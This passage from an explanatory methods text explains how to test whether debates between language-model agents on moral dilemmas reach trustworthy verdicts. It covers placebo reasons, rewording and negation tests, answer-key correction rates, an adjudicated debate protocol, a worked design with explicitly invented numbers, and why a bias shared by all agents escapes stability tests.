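Brockers and colleagues tested how much starting views matter by giving two agents every combination of five opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and running 25 discussions for each of the 25 combinations. If agents reach the same final opinion from every combination, their starting views didn't decide the outcome. But the agents may never have held those views, since some failed to express their assigned opinion even before the discussion began. A tester should therefore measure opinions at that point too.

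It also helps to ask the model for its opinion without assigning one. If the agents converge on a view close to this default, the discussion may have contributed little. A harder test would use agents that hold their opposing views more firmly. Training separate versions of a model on different opinions can help, as Brockers and colleagues found using Mixtral and opinions on climate change.

Replacing peers' reasons with irrelevant ones works like a placebo in a drug trial. Bertalanič and Fortuna did this by showing agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which also removed the peers' answers to the current problem. On a moral question, a program could pass on each peer's real verdict but attach reasons from another dilemma. If agents change their verdicts as often as they do with the real reasons, the reasons make no difference, and the agents are responding to the verdicts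 or using a second chance to answer.

If relevant reasons change more verdicts than irrelevant ones do, they have some influence, but that doesn't show they are good reasons. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, plausible but mistaken explanations made models more likely to adopt a wrong answer. Reasons from another dilemma are also an imperfect placebo because they may not be entirely irrelevant. An argument about personal autonomy in one family quarrel might apply to another.

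### Rewording the question

In their main experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote each of 2,939 dilemmas in 11 ways and collected about 129,000 verdicts from the same four models. The table shows how often a verdict changed.

| Change to the text | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits | Adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cues | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
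| New narration | Calling the narrator "the main person" | 24.3% |

When each model judged the same unchanged text three times, its verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits have little effect beyond this random variation. But by chance, one new answer will differ from the usual verdict less often than three answers will differ among themselves, so small edits may have had some real effect. This seems most likely for GPT-4.1, where small edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, but repeated verdicts on unchanged text differed in only 3.9% of cases.

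Retelling the posts changes verdicts much more than random variation does, but the point of view may not be the main reason. The original posts were already in the first person. One of the new versions kept the first person and mostly removed the forum's language, for example by asking "Am I at fault?" instead of "AITA?", and the instructions to the models were changed to match. This version still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version, so most of the effect probably comes from leaving the forum's format.

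How stable a procedure looks also depends on the choice of dilemmas, because almost any procedure would look stable on a set of easy cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person.

It can be hard to decide which changes shouldn't matter. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. When a rewrite replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Some people might call this a failure because the events were the same, while others might think his lack of self-doubt is relevant to how he treats her. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all of them kept the core conflict, but that judgment is partly a moral one.

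Negation is a cleaner test, because its effect on a consistent agent is predictable. Let $x$ be an agent's opinion of a statement on Brockers and colleagues' scale from −2 to +2, and let $x'$ be its opinion of the negated statement. A consistent agent has $x' = -x$. For other agents, we can separate a view from a general tendency to agree:

$$\text{view} = \frac{x - x'}{2}, \qquad \text{tendency to agree} = \frac{x + x'}{2}.$$

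Suppose an agent rates "abortions should be legal" +1.5 and "abortions should not be legal" +0.5. Its view is +0.5 and its tendency to agree is +1, so most of its apparent support for legal abortion comes from agreeing with whatever it reads. An agent that passes this test has a consistent view, which may still be wrong.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested single models. A debate might reduce or increase the models' sensitivity to wording, so a tester would need to run whole debates on each version of the text.

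### Borrowing an answer key

We can measure correction and subversion by running the same debate on questions with known answers, without showing the key to the agents. In the model of gains and losses, discussion helps only agents whose accuracy starts below the limit $a/(a+b)$. These are the limits implied by the correction rates ($a$) and subversion rates ($b$) that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured:

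| Model | School maths (GSM-Hard) | Exam questions (MMLU-Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 42% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 13% | 54% |

Suppose a group of Qwen agents is right 65% of the time. The rates from school maths predict that discussion will help, while those from exam questions predict harm. If the rates can differ so much between two sets of questions with known answers, we have little reason to assume they carry over to ethics.

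Even if they did carry over, we couldn't use them to tell whether discussion helps. That depends on whether the agents start above or below the limit, and on moral questions we don't know how often the agents start out right.

Questions with known answers would be more useful if they resembled the moral ones. A tester could ask about facts in the same dilemmas, such as whether the narrator had promised to pay. If discussion makes agents misremember the promise, we have a good reason to distrust their verdict about blame. If it corrects their misreadings, it has helped, though agents who have the facts right can still make bad moral judgments.

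### Scoring how well a position survives criticism

Giovannelli and Kent take a different approach with their protocol for *defeasible* conclusions, which better reasoning could overturn. When one agent challenges a point in another's map of claims, the defender refutes the challenge, concedes it or puts it off. The adjudicator then gives each side a score for logic, $\sigma_L$, and one for ethics, $\sigma_E$, and combines them:

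$$\sigma = w_L\,\sigma_L + w_E\,\sigma_E, \qquad w_L + w_E = 1.$$

A side wins the exchange if its combined score is ahead by a set margin. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved. An agent that loses a defence has to weaken its position.

Instead of accuracy, Giovannelli and Kent track the strength of each agent's thesis, how its beliefs change over the rounds, and a performance score between −1 and 1, averaged over all exchanges. A successful challenge or defence scores 1, a failed defence scores −1 and a failed challenge scores −0.5. In an unresolved exchange, the defender scores 0.25 and the challenger scores 0.

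One experiment tested how much the results depend on the adjudicator's values. An "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debated whether free will exists, ten times for each kind of adjudicator. Each agent started every debate with the same beliefs. The ethical standard was deontological, and the agent with the higher performance score won.

| Adjudicator's standard | Debates won by Empiricist | Debates won by Supernaturalist | Final thesis strengths | Unresolved exchanges |
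|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8 | 2 | 0.46 and 0.35 | 7.8% |
| Both equally | 10 | 0 | 0.49 and 0.37 | 11.8% |
| Ethics | 2 | 9 | 0.52 and 0.52 | 73.2% |

(The wins in the last row add up to 11, probably because of a tie.)

The winner reversed when the adjudicator used only ethics, but the two theses ended equally strong, so the two measures conflict on whether the Supernaturalist's position was better. Nearly three-quarters of exchanges were unresolved under this standard because the agents mostly argued points that had no ethical side, so the reversal is based on a small share of the exchanges.

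A strong thesis can also rest on bad evidence. Giovannelli and Kent print one agent's final beliefs in full, and some of the sources the agent cites look invented, such as "Doe & Roe (2024)", which supports an item with a strength of 0.75. The protocol makes such weak points easier for people to find, but thesis strength alone doesn't reveal them.

### A worked design

Several of these tests fit into one experiment. All the numbers in this example are invented.

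Two different models, A and B, debate 200 dilemmas and must either blame the narrator or clear them. In every debate, one model starts by arguing for blame and the other for clearing. The experimenter varies which model speaks first and which one starts with blame. This gives four versions of each debate, and the pattern of final verdicts shows what decided them:

| What decides the verdict | A first, A blames | A first, B blames | B first, A blames | B first, B blames |
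|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Speaking first | Blame | Clear | Clear | Blame |
| Model A's stubbornness | Blame | Clear | Blame | Clear |

A placebo arm repeats all four versions, but each model reads its opponent's real verdict paired with reasons taken from an unrelated dilemma. That makes eight debates per dilemma, or 1,600 in total. Both models also answer each dilemma independently, without an assigned view, enough times that a vote over their answers uses as much compute as a debate.

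Here are three results the experiment might give:

| Number of dilemmas, out of 200 | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in all four versions | 150 | 60 | 160 |
| Same verdict in all four placebo versions | 70 | 58 | 158 |
| Verdict follows the first speaker | 10 | 80 | 12 |
| Verdict follows model A's assigned view | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| Same verdict in all four versions, but different from the vote | 30 | 3 | 2 |

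Result 1 would be evidence that the deliberation is useful. The verdict usually depends on the case and becomes much less stable when the reasons are irrelevant, so the reasons seem to matter. On 30 dilemmas, the discussion also leads to a stable verdict that differs from the one a vote would have given. A reviewer could read those 30 debates to see whether the agents corrected a factual mistake or noticed something missing from the independent answers.

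Result 2 would count against the debate, because speaking order or one model's failure to change its answer decides 120 of the 200 verdicts. In Result 3, the verdicts are more stable than in Result 1, but irrelevant reasons work just as well as relevant ones, and the vote nearly always gives the same verdict as the debate. The models are probably returning to their default views, and the discussion adds almost nothing.

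Random variation limits how often the verdicts can match. If each debate departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time, all four versions will match in about $0.95^4 = 81\%$ of cases, even if speaking order and starting views have no effect. The 75% in Result 1 is close to that limit. If verdicts were coin flips, all four would match 12.5% of the time.

### Why a shared bias passes every test

Tests of stability compare one version of a debate with another, so they can't detect a bias that is the same in both. Suppose the score in favour of blame in version $c$ is

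$$v_c = m + b + e_c,$$

where $m$ is the score the case deserves, $b$ is a bias that all the agents share, and $e_c$ is the effect of that version's speaking order, starting views or wording. The difference between two versions is

$$v_1 - v_2 = e_1 - e_2.$$

The bias $b$ cancels out of the difference, so it could have any value even when the difference is zero. A large difference means that at least one version must be distorting the verdict.

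A shared bias could even produce Result 1. Suppose both models give personal autonomy too much weight, and they debate whether a woman was wrong to refuse to move home and care for her sick father. Whichever model argues for autonomy wins, regardless of who speaks first or how the story is worded. Irrelevant reasons don't have the same effect, because it is the appeal to autonomy that persuades the models. The debate may also overturn the vote if some of the independent answers overlooked autonomy. Running the same debate on arithmetic or on facts from the story wouldn't reveal the bias, because autonomy doesn't affect those answers.

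Tests without an answer key can show that a debate procedure is bad, but a procedure can pass them and still be bad. Using different models helps only with biases that they don't share.
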